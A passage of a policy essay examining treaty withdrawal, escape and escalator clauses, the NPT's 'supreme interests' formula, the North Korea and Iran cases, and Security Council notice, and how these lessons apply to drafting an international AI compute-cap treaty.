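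A government with no right to withdraw might also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that a non-member's progress toward more advanced AI could count as one, although the members would probably have foreseen that danger when they signed. If such progress is a good reason for a member to act, the treaty should specify what that member may do in response.

### Escape at a price

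A treaty could instead let a state break some of its rules for a while without leaving. Koremenos found such escape clauses in 19 per cent of the sampled agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent. Some evidence suggests that escape clauses attract members. Peacock and colleagues scored environmental agreements from 0 to 3 for flexibility within the treaty, which includes exceptions, reservations and the ability to modify the agreement. Each additional point roughly doubled the odds that a state would sign.

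The best-studied escape clause is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement from 1947 to 1994. It let a government temporarily raise trade barriers if an unforeseen increase in imports seriously injured its producers. If the government did not compensate the countries affected, they could withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value.

In 2001, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner published a model of why governments should have to give something up to use an escape clause. Domestic pressure on governments rises and falls unpredictably. If governments gave up nothing by using the clause, they would use it all the time. If there were no clause, a government under extreme pressure would cheat, and the agreement might collapse. A suitable sacrifice discourages casual use but is still smaller than what a government would lose by cheating.

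To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that breaking the rules for a year gains a government 10 in normal times and 50 in a crisis, but that it loses 40 because cheating makes the agreement collapse. It will obey in normal times and cheat in a crisis. Now suppose it can pay 20 for a year's relief from the rules. It still obeys in normal times, because the price exceeds the gain. In a crisis, paying for relief leaves it with 30 and cheating leaves it with 10, so it pays, and the agreement survives. Any price between 10 and 40 would have the same effect.

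In practice, the clause worked somewhat differently. Helfer reports that GATT members used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but that compensation and retaliation dwindled until they played only a trivial role. Governments came to rely instead on requiring a state to prove that it meets the conditions for relief and letting others challenge its claim before a tribunal, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. Either check can deter abuse, but both depend on having time to repair the damage afterwards.

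That assumption fails for a prohibited training run. A government can repeal a tariff at the end of the year, but a model trained during that year would still exist. Even if the state deleted it, the researchers would keep what they had learned. The price mechanism also fails. If a forbidden system would be worth 1,000 to a state in any year, crisis or not, the price of relief would have to exceed 1,000 to deter casual use. It would also have to stay below 40, or the state would prefer to cheat, so no price would work. Drafters could widen the range by greatly increasing the penalties for cheating, but those penalties would have to be comparable to the value of the system.

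A narrower kind of relief is more promising. If a government feared losing a particular benefit, such as a medical research system slightly above the cap, the members could approve only that training run and inspect it throughout. This would help only if inspectors could tell before training began whether the system was likely to be dangerous.

### The escalator clause

The 1930 London Naval Treaty limited the warships of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, therefore let a member exceed its own limits if it decided that new construction by a country outside them materially affected its national security. The member had to tell the others how many extra tons it needed, in which categories of ship and why. They could then make proportionate increases in the same categories.

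The clause was self-judging, like a supreme-interests clause, but it produced a much smaller change because the treaty continued and the increase was specific and known to everyone. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 went further. Besides offering relief tied to other countries' shipbuilding, it let a member depart from its building programme for the current year if it judged that any other change of circumstances materially affected its security.

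States used this kind of relief in 1938. Japan, which had not joined the 1936 treaty, refused to confirm that its new battleships would stay within the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, so the United States, Britain and France raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. No member had to withdraw, but the members had loosened their limit because of a non-member's plans.

An AI treaty could apply the same idea to its compute cap. Finke already treats raising the cap as a way to relax the treaty in stages, but in response to progress in safety rather than an outside threat. Finke's example of a reason to withdraw is that a non-member that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap. Under an escalator clause, the members could respond by raising the cap from 10^24 to, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP for one year. They could then stay ahead of that non-member while keeping their own chips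 under inspection. This would be much better than one member leaving and building in secret.

The danger of raising the cap would depend on when the members did it. A cap of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is still below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, so a single increase soon after the treaty took effect would only allow training runs smaller than those developers had already completed. But Finke notes that better algorithms and training data will keep improving AI even under a fixed cap. After ten years, the same increase might be enough to produce a system that the treaty was meant to prevent. A higher compute cap could then cause the disaster itself, whereas more battleships only enlarged a problem the naval powers already had. An AI escalator would therefore need an absolute ceiling that fell as algorithms improved. If an outsider exceeded that ceiling, the members would have to stop the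 outsider, because matching it would defeat the purpose of the treaty.

The clause could also give a member that wanted a higher cap a reason to quietly help a non-member obtain chips and then point to the non-member's progress. This would be easier if each state could judge for itself whether the condition was met. A better trigger would be a finding by the treaty's inspection agency that an outsider had assembled a specified amount of computing capacity. But the agency could not inspect a non-member's facilities, so it would depend on intelligence from member governments, some of which might want it to find that the threshold had been reached.

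Fear of a cheating rival inside the treaty calls for a different response. Raising the cap for everyone would reward the cheat, and waiting to prove the violation might take too long. The other members would need quick inspections and perhaps a right to suspend some of their duties. Smaller states may also worry that the strongest members will control the treaty's institutions. Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021) observe in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* that powerful states find it difficult to reassure weaker ones on this point when they create a treaty body. A temporary increase in the compute cap would not address that worry, so smaller states would want a vote or the right to leave.

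No temporary measure would satisfy a government that had stopped believing in the danger. It would see the cap as a permanent loss of wealth and military power for no good reason, and a year's relief would only postpone the dispute. If it could not persuade the others to change the treaty, it would have to obey, cheat or withdraw.

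## Does having to cite "supreme interests" restrain a state from leaving?

A supreme-interests clause does little to stop a determined government from leaving a treaty. The departing state itself judges whether its supreme interests are at stake, and in the best-known cases other states' objections to its reasons had no legal effect. The wording still matters somewhat, because it determines what a government has to explain to its rivals and how easily they can accuse it of bad faith.

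Article X of the NPT is the best-known clause of this kind. A member may leave if, in its own judgment, its "supreme interests" are in danger because of extraordinary events connected with what the treaty covers.

### What the negotiators meant

The "supreme interests" formula comes from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, the negotiators first discussed three specific grounds for leaving: a violation by another party, a threatening nuclear explosion by a non-member, and an explosion that nobody could trace to a particular state. They chose the general phrase "related to the subject matter" instead, because the Soviet Union did not want to name potential nuclear powers such as China. The phrase could still cover a Chinese test.

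The clause also contains the words "in exercising its national sovereignty", which reflect a disagreement between the superpowers. American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause because they thought the Senate would not approve the treaty without one. Soviet negotiators thought every state could leave a treaty anyway, and worried that a detailed clause would imply otherwise. The final text sets conditions but presents withdrawal as a sovereign right.

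The NPT kept the 1963 wording but also required a withdrawing state to notify the UN Security Council and describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, said these requirements restrain hasty withdrawal but leave the basic right to withdraw intact.

The vague wording also helped win over hesitant governments. West Germany and Italy feared that NATO might dissolve and leave them without nuclear protection, and the wording let them assume they could then withdraw. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that would qualify as grounds for withdrawal.

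The treaty defines none of its key terms. An extraordinary event must be outside the normal course of international relations, but Evans (2021) argues in *Going, Going, Gone?* that it need not be unforeseeable. Many governments in the NPT talks regarded a violation by another member as a possible ground for withdrawal, and any state that signs a treaty can foresee that another member might violate it. The clause is therefore easier to use than the Vienna Convention's rule on unforeseen changes of circumstances.

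Events involving nuclear weapons are clearly related to the NPT's subject matter. Since the treaty is also meant to reduce the risk of war, Evans thinks a state could plausibly stretch "subject matter" to cover security threats more generally. Lawyers usually take "supreme interests" to mean security interests, but the departing state decides what those are.

### Can anyone overrule the departing state?

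Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that the withdrawal clause is self-judging, meaning that the departing state decides whether its conditions are met. A member may leave if "it decides" that they are, and its notice must describe the events "it regards" as having jeopardized its interests. The treaty creates no body to review the decision, and Joyner finds nothing in the negotiating history that contradicts this reading. Other governments can criticize the reasons but cannot veto the exit. The United States conceded in a 2007 paper for an NPT meeting that members had no power to stop a withdrawal even if they considered the reasons "frivolous or improper".

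In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), George Bunn, who served on the American delegation that negotiated the NPT, and the lawyer John Rhinelander question how free a state is to leave. They start from the two duties that the NPT added to the 1963 text. During the negotiations, Brazil objected that these duties would restrict withdrawal, and the Soviet representative defended them by pointing to the Security Council's responsibility for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander infer that the negotiators wanted the Council to examine withdrawals and, where necessary, to delay or prevent them.

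This is a weaker limit on the formula than it first appears, because under the UN Charter the Council can act when it finds a threat to the peace, whether or not the departing state's reasons are good. It could sanction a state that left after a terrible attack if the exit endangered others, and take no action against one that left for a frivolous reason but had no interest in nuclear weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander's argument is therefore compatible with most of Joyner's, since a state can be the only judge of its own supreme interests and still face orders from the Council.

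Some lawyers do treat the conditions as an objective test. In a separate article with Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator of the NPT, Bunn argued that North Korea's reasons for leaving the treaty did not meet the required standard. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, said that the state of war and the American nuclear arsenal that North Korea complained about were not extraordinary events, because both had existed when it joined in 1985. That is a sensible reading of "extraordinary", but if no one can enforce it, a government that disagrees can leave anyway.

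The dispute extends to the notice period, where it could do more damage to an AI treaty. The lawyer Masahiko Asada argues, and Joyner and Evans agree, that a state that gives defective notice has still left the treaty and owes at most some form of reparation. Frederic Kirgis, another lawyer, reads the NPT's three months as a promise to give notice, so breaking it does not necessarily invalidate the exit. These views are hard to reconcile with the general rule, which Helfer describes, that an attempt to exit has no effect unless it meets the legal conditions. If Asada and Kirgis are right, a state could leave an AI treaty overnight and owe only compensation for skipping the twelve months' notice. Drafters can prevent this by specifying that no withdrawal takes effect until the full notice period has passed.

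### What a duty of good faith adds

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Joyner accepts that this duty applies to withdrawal, and takes it to mean that the departing state must be sincere and not use its stated reasons as a pretext. A state that invented a threat would violate it even under a self-judging clause.

A state can act in good faith even if it leaves a treaty in order to do what the treaty forbids. Evans observes that the states that left arms treaties under these clauses went on to develop or test what the treaties had restricted, and there would often be little point in leaving otherwise. But good faith does rule out lying about the reason. A government that left an AI treaty because it expected to win the race would be acting in bad faith if it blamed a secret Chinese project that it did not believe existed.

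Insincerity is hard to prove, though a state's later conduct can provide some evidence. Less than three weeks after leaving the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States tested a missile the treaty had banned, and Russia cited the speed of the test as a sign of bad faith. A large training run soon after a state left an AI treaty would raise similar suspicions, but by then the state would already be out.

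Evans sees a more practical benefit in pointing to something that has already happened instead of a predicted danger. A state that can do so is more likely to persuade other governments to accept its departure and less likely to face sanctions.

### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, and his government sent notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002.

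In its notice, the United States said that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and that it now had a cooperative relationship with Russia. It also said that other states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. Bush was more direct in public, saying that the treaty prevented the government from building defences it believed the country needed.

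These reasons do not fully fit the formula. Evans reports that the notice did not call any particular event extraordinary. The legal scholar Elizabeth Penney argued that the United States could not in good faith rely on the Soviet collapse a decade after it happened, but accepted that the newer threats might justify leaving. Christer Ahlström found the alleged threats too vague and doubted that the spread of missiles fell within the subject matter of a treaty on missile defence. Evans reasonably replies that stopping long-range missiles is the whole purpose of missile defence.

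Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had not yet taken effect, but it did not challenge the withdrawal's legal validity. Joyner takes the lack of a legal challenge as evidence that states accept the clause as self-judging. Even Bunn and Rhinelander write that the United States acted lawfully. Rhinelander had been legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty.

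Russia's silence is only modest evidence about the law, because a government may have many reasons not to start a legal argument it cannot win. It is better evidence about practice, since a powerful state left a major arms treaty that obstructed a technology it wanted, and the "supreme interests" clause required little more than a short explanation.

### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran has so far remained in the NPT, although it has a stronger case for leaving than the United States had in 2001 for leaving the ABM Treaty. Joyner argued in 2012 that Iran's complaints, including sanctions and alleged cyberattacks on its nuclear facilities, were at least as compelling as the American reasons. Evans reached a similar conclusion after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, reimposed sanctions and, in January 2020, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Evans doubted that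 economic sanctions were related to the NPT's subject matter, but thought the use of force against Iran could count as an extraordinary event.

Iran's case for leaving became stronger in June 2025, when the United States bombed its nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Abbas Golroo, head of the Iranian parliament's foreign relations committee, said that Iran could now leave under Article X, according to Iran International's *Iran has legal right to exit NPT after US strikes, MP says* (2025). Kwong (2025), in *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, agreed that Iran had a "fairly straightforward case" and expected little resistance from the many governments that had opposed the strikes. The attacks seem to meet all three conditions. They were extraordinary, they hit nuclear facilities that the treaty required Iran to keep under inspection, and bombing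 by two nuclear powers is among the gravest threats to a state's security.

Under the NPT's existing text, past violations do not take away the right to leave, though one could object that Iran should not benefit from a crisis it helped to cause. Evans notes that Iran had violated its inspection agreement in the past, but did not find that it had violated the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons. In 2004, Germany proposed barring withdrawal by any state in breach of the NPT, or even accused of a breach. NPT members did not adopt the proposal, which would have let a hostile government trap a member in the treaty just by accusing it.

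An objection that the state acted in bad faith could be more serious. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, thought Iran should withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once it had a nuclear weapon. If the government did that, it would already have broken the treaty's central promise, and other states would have good grounds to call its stated reasons a pretext.

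The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later, a member of parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT. The bill would need approval from parliament and the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, according to Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days set aside to negotiate a final agreement ended on 17 August without a clear result. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said in September that the government had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Rezaei later said Iran could leave if the fighting resumed.

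As of late November 2026, several bills to withdraw Iran from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were awaiting a decision by the country's leaders. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that Ebrahim Azizi, head of the parliament's national security committee, said parliament was ready to act urgently once the leaders agreed.

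Iran has had a good legal case for leaving for well over a year, so the legal conditions do not explain why it has stayed. The likely consequences of leaving are a better explanation. Ardestani warned that even announcing or debating withdrawal could do the country further harm, and Evans had predicted that an exit might lead to more sanctions or a pre-emptive attack. The clause also suits a government that wants to bargain. Because Iran can decide for itself what counts as an extraordinary event, it can tie its threat to leave to whatever it wants the United States to do or not do.

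### Which events would count under an AI treaty?

Both the MIRI draft and Miotti and Wasil's treaty use a supreme-interests clause, so a state wanting to leave either would face the same questions.

A rival's secret training run above the compute cap would be the easiest case for citing supreme interests. It resembles the first ground that the test ban negotiators discussed and would directly threaten the security of every member that had complied. The accused state would presumably deny the charge, and the accuser might refuse to reveal how it knew. If the treaty's inspection agency had found nothing, the other members would have to decide whom to believe. Even if they rejected the accusation, a self-judging clause would still let the accuser leave.

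An outsider approaching the cap resembles the second ground, a threatening nuclear test by a non-member. But the clause covers events that "have jeopardized" a state's supreme interests, so on a strict reading a member would have to wait until the outsider was already dangerous and then serve its notice period. Brazil proposed in the NPT talks that members should also be able to leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" those interests, but the final text did not include this. The ABM case supports a looser reading, because the United States justified its withdrawal partly by citing missiles that other states were still developing. An AI treaty could settle this by covering events that are likely to jeopardize a member's supreme interests.

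A scientific finding that AI is less dangerous than the members had thought would be harder to use as grounds for leaving. It would be related to the treaty's subject matter and might well be extraordinary, but it would not in itself endanger the departing state's supreme interests. The state would also have to argue that the cap was now depriving it of something vital, such as AI systems for defence, without any benefit in return. Bush made a similar argument against the ABM Treaty. Other members could contest this claim more effectively than one based on secret intelligence, because their own scientists could examine the evidence. If the finding held up, it would also be a reason to raise the cap for everyone.

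Economic loss is the weakest ground for withdrawal. The cost of a compute cap is clearly related to the treaty, but it would hardly be extraordinary, because members would have accepted it when they joined. Supreme interests are also usually understood as security interests, not economic ones. A government could argue that slower growth would eventually leave it militarily weak. Nobody could overrule that argument either, although it would probably persuade few other governments.

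### Three alternatives to the formula

An AI treaty could let states leave without giving any reason, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Romania sought something close to this in 1967, when it proposed deleting the NPT's requirement to describe the extraordinary events. It argued that the departing government alone should decide what to put in its notice. Since the formula restrains states so little, dropping it would lose little legal protection. Governments would also no longer have to choose between revealing their intelligence and making a vague accusation that might increase tensions.

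The objection to dropping the required statement of reasons is that the other members would lose information when they most needed it. Nielsen and Simpson point out that such a statement allows a faster and more specific diplomatic response. If China gave notice because it suspected a secret American data centre, the United States could offer an inspection. If China gave no reason, the United States might assume that it was leaving to race ahead in AI, and start preparing to do the same.

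Drafters could instead list the only grounds for withdrawal. Egypt suggested during the NPT negotiations that withdrawal should depend on a violation of the treaty or on one country supplying nuclear weapons to another. An AI treaty might list a confirmed training run above the cap and an outsider's acquisition of a specified number of chips. Such a list would exclude economic loss as a ground and make false claims easier to recognize.

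A closed list of grounds for withdrawal written today could omit the most important danger of 2035, perhaps a training method that needs far less computation than the cap allows. A state facing an unlisted emergency would have to accept the danger or break the treaty. Some grounds could also discourage states from joining. Nigeria wanted to allow withdrawal if another state's refusal to join the NPT threatened the balance of power in its region, and Canada objected that governments might delay ratification while they waited to see who else would join. A list also does not settle who decides whether a listed event has occurred. If the departing state decides, it still judges for itself whether it may leave, though against more specific grounds.

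The third alternative is to give that decision to a technical body, such as the treaty's inspection agency. A state could leave only after the agency had confirmed the violation or the outsider's progress. This is the only one of the three alternatives that could legally stop a state from leaving, so it would be the hardest for governments to accept. The United States and China would each have to let an international agency decide whether their survival was at stake, using evidence that might be incomplete or that they were unwilling to share. A rival accused of cheating would have a strong incentive to obstruct the investigation, and a state that was right about the danger could lose months waiting for permission to respond.

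A milder version would require the agency to publish its assessment within, say, 30 days of a notice, but give it no power to block the exit. That would help the other members tell a real emergency from a pretext, but it could also expose the agency to retaliation. Kwong describes how Iran blamed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, for the 2025 strikes and then suspended cooperation with it. An AI agency that publicly rejected a major power's reasons for leaving might likewise lose access to that country's chips before the notice period ended.

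## What does notifying the UN Security Council achieve?

When a state must notify the UN Security Council before withdrawing, the Council learns that the withdrawal may threaten the peace while there is still time to respond. Notice gives the Council no new powers, and a permanent member can still veto a response. China twice resisted strong measures over North Korea's announced withdrawal from the NPT, and the Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. This problem would be worse for an AI treaty, because the two states whose withdrawal would matter most, the United States and China, both have vetoes.

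### What the negotiators wanted from the notice

Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice was meant to give the Council three months to consider a withdrawal before it took effect. The Council would also have the departing state's statement of reasons, which would presumably contain that state's best arguments.

Nielsen and Simpson also report that Mohammed Shaker, the historian of the negotiations, considered the Council a suitable place to send the notice because a state would probably leave over a security problem, and its departure might mean that it was about to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil objected that a withdrawal was not automatically the Council's business, and that the Council would include states outside the treaty, which should have no role in decisions about it.

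Brazil's second point could be a real difficulty for an AI treaty. Suppose a member leaves because a state outside the treaty is close to building a forbidden system, and that state has a seat on the Council. The member would have to tell that state exactly what it feared.

### The Council's own powers

The Council gets its authority from the UN Charter. Under Article 39 it can find that a situation threatens international peace. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorize force under Article 42, and UN members must carry out its binding decisions. These powers don't depend on a treaty's notice rule. As Bunn and Rhinelander point out, the Council can still act after the three-month notice period ends. It could also act against a state that left without notice or never joined.

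Bunn and Rhinelander believe the Council can delay or prevent a state's exit from the NPT. They argue that the treaty's members consented to this by accepting the notice rule. Nielsen and Simpson think the Council can review and judge the state's reasons but cannot veto the exit. The practical difference seems small. If the Council ordered a state to keep observing the NPT's limits, the state would have to obey under the UN Charter, even if it had left the treaty. It accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, so the extra consent in the NPT adds little.

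The notice adds a fixed starting date, a written explanation and an obvious reason to put the matter on the Council's agenda. These are useful, but if a government has already announced its withdrawal publicly, the Council knows most of what it needs to know.

To use its powers, the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of its five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain.

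### North Korea's first notice, 1993

In early 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected that North Korea was secretly separating plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The agency's Board of Governors called for special inspections at sites that North Korea had not let inspectors visit. In March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited a joint US-South Korean military exercise and the Board's demand for inspections, which it said relied on intelligence fabricated by the United States. Most Security Council members thought these reasons inadequate.

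The IAEA referred the case to the Council a month later. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, four of the five permanent members and most of the elected members appeared ready to demand that North Korea remain in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. The Council instead adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to admit inspectors without requiring it to, and North Korea refused.

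North Korea was also talking to the United States, and in June 1993 it suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Bunn and Rhinelander credit the suspension to former President Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea, but that visit took place in June 1994. It led to further talks and to the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium programme for nearly a decade.

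The three-month notice period helped somewhat in 1993 by giving the United States time to negotiate. It is hard to tell how much the Council contributed. Its resolution may have added some pressure but did not persuade North Korea to open the disputed sites.

### The second notice, 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of working to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its allies stopped the fuel oil shipments they had promised under the deal. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice. It argued that all but one day of the notice period had run in 1993, so it would be out of the treaty the next day. Around the same time, it expelled the IAEA's inspectors and resumed its plutonium work.

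China again opposed action by the Council and insisted on negotiations. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it blocked even an order for North Korea to keep complying with the NPT while the Council considered its reasons for leaving. China began hosting talks that April, but they had made little progress by 2005.

Christopher Ford, a senior American nonproliferation official until 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China's efforts prevented the Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT until the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions and kept tightening them until 2017.

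In its first sanctions resolution, Resolution 1718, the Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to observe the obligations of an NPT member. This is the clearest evidence that the Council's powers do not depend on the notice period, which had expired more than three years earlier by North Korea's count. North Korea ignored the order and has since built intercontinental missiles.

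Earlier action might not have changed this outcome, since more than a decade of sanctions has not persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. But in 2003 North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, and the Council had more to gain from acting then than in 2006. A delay that long would be far more damaging under an AI treaty if a departing state could build a forbidden system in a few months.

### Has North Korea left the NPT?

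More than two decades later, governments have not settled whether North Korea is still a member. The argument starts with the one-day notice. The Vienna Convention has a rule on revoking a notice but none on suspending one. If the 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to restart the notice period in January 2003 and could not have left before April. If the suspension only paused the notice period, one day was enough. Some of the lawyers discussed earlier would say that North Korea has left even if its notice was too short.

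The withdrawal's validity is also disputed because North Korea was violating the treaty when it left, and many governments never accepted its reasons. But the NPT has no body that can rule on the dispute, and its members have avoided deciding. Ford recounts that officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member and throwing it away would have implied that the withdrawal had taken effect.

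The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, published during the 2026 NPT conference, says that the other members do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legally valid. Ford is less sure that they agree on this. If they accept the withdrawal, they concede that a state can break the treaty and then leave it on a day's notice, but if they reject it, the NPT has a member that has openly violated its central promise for twenty years.

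North Korea's method would be even more dangerous in a treaty with a longer notice period. Under the MIRI draft, a state might give its twelve months' notice, suspend it the day before it took effect, and claim the right to leave on one day's notice for years afterwards. Its rivals would have to plan for it to leave at any time. Drafters can prevent this with one sentence saying that a state may cancel its notice but not suspend it, and that any new notice restarts the full period.

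### Attempts to make the Council respond

After 2003, several proposals aimed to make the Council's response more automatic. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that every notice of withdrawal from the NPT should prompt a Council review. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted immediate checks, ordered by the Council if necessary, on whether the departing state had complied with the treaty.

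At the NPT review conference in May 2005, the United States proposed that the Council meet promptly whenever it received a withdrawal notice and consider every option the Charter allows. *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) reproduces the main points of the American speech. The United States also urged the IAEA's Board to act whatever the Council did. The Board would consider how to keep the state's nuclear material under inspection, report any outstanding violations and suspend technical aid. This was a sensible precaution, since a veto in the Council cannot stop the Board. But delegates spent the first three weeks of the four-week conference on procedure and agreed on no final document (Harvey, 2010, *Major Proposals to Strengthen the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*).

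Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left the NPT, proposed a more ambitious solution. In a 2020 paper that Ford summarizes, he accepted that nobody could deny members the right to withdraw, but suggested that the Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, declaring every notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace. In a milder version, the declaration would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation of its inspection agreement. The resolution would also expand inspections of states found in violation and keep some duties in force after a state had left.

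Such a standing resolution is useful because it partly reverses the effect of the veto. In 2003, China could protect North Korea by refusing to support a new resolution. If a standing resolution had already been in force, China would have needed a new one to cancel it, and the United States could have vetoed that.

A standing resolution avoids a later veto only for the consequences it imposes itself. If it only declares that a withdrawal threatens peace and leaves the penalties for later, the Council must vote again, and a permanent member can block that vote. The declaration alone would probably achieve little. In January 1992, the leaders of the Council's members called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, but the Council could not agree on a firm response to North Korea the next year.

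### What became of the proposals

The Council has not adopted Goldschmidt's resolution. The closest it has come is Resolution 1887, which it approved unanimously in September 2009. In it, the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and encouraged suppliers of nuclear material to secure its return if the buyer left the treaty. But Ford describes the resolution as non-binding, and it does not specify what the Council would do after meeting. No state has given notice since, so nobody knows whether the Council would keep its promise.

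The next serious attempt had unusually broad support. Thirty-nine states, including all five permanent members of the Council, jointly submitted the NPT Review Conference working paper *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). It recommended that the three-month notice period run in full from the day a state sends its formal notice, and that no earlier declaration or letter shorten it. This would have ruled out another one-day exit. The paper also recommended that the NPT's members and the Council each hold consultations, and that the members ask the IAEA's Board to meet.

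The paper would not have committed the Council to any decision, which may be why China and Russia could support it. Ford blames them for the Council's paralysis and argues that they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Their support for the paper is still some evidence against this view, because it shows they were at least willing to endorse a full notice period and a discussion.

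Ford also reports that many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, oppose anything that would make it harder for states without nuclear weapons to leave the NPT. They regard the treaty as unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Ford rejects much of their reasoning but accepts that it is odd to change the terms of withdrawal after states have joined. Negotiators of an AI treaty can avoid that complaint by settling the terms before anyone signs.

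The 2015 and 2022 conferences both failed to agree on a final document. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by eleven states including Australia, Canada and Sweden, still covered withdrawal among other subjects, and the United Nations listed withdrawal among the expected topics for 2026.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, so it adopted nothing on withdrawal. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the themes of the final draft, and withdrawal is not among them. The conference president had removed the references to North Korea, and South Korea's delegate called this deeply regrettable. The next conference is due in 2031.

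The main obstacle to an agreed document at the 2026 review conference was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, and Iran rejected it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference worked by consensus, so a state whose conduct was in question could block the entire document.

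### If the United States or China left an AI treaty

The Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China for leaving an AI treaty, because the country concerned would veto them. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule does not cover sanctions or force. Extending it to cover them would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

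A permanent member cannot veto a Council meeting, however, because the decision to meet is procedural and needs only nine votes. If the United States gave notice, the Council could still ask it to explain why. The explanation might help if other members had misunderstood the reason, but the United States and China would probably learn more by talking directly.

Notice to the Council could be more useful if a third country left. Suppose a state with several large data centres withdraws, while the United States and China both want it to stay. They could support a Council order requiring the state to keep its chips under inspection, and ban chip sales to it until it complied. Each would be acting out of self-interest, because it would fear that the other might secretly use those data centres.

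But North Korea was also a third country, and China protected it. The United States or China might do the same for a partner whose data centres it relied on. Russia, France or Britain could also use a veto, even if it had never joined the treaty.

The best time to deal with this is when the treaty is signed, before any government knows which of its friends will want to leave. The United States and China could then sponsor a standing resolution like Goldschmidt's that includes the inspection order and the chip ban. Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a precedent for general rules of this kind. It required all states to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The Council would also have to find that leaving an AI treaty can threaten peace, because its leaders' 1992 statement concerned weapons, and a training run is not obviously a weapon.

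Smaller countries could fairly object that such a resolution would in practice bind everyone except the powers that wrote it. It might formally cover the United States and China, and neither could repeal it alone, but the other members would have no safe way to force either one to comply.

### Whom should an AI treaty require a state to notify?

The treaty's inspection agency should receive the notice first. It would already know where the departing state's declared chips were, and it could send inspectors without waiting for the Security Council to agree. In 1993, the IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Council within a month, while the Council struggled to agree on what to ask for. But an agency's authority comes from the treaty, so it may lose its access when the state leaves, while the Council would keep its authority.

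A treaty can require a withdrawing state to notify both the other members and the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty do. Adding them to the MIRI draft's notice rule would take one line and remove any doubt about when everyone else finds out.

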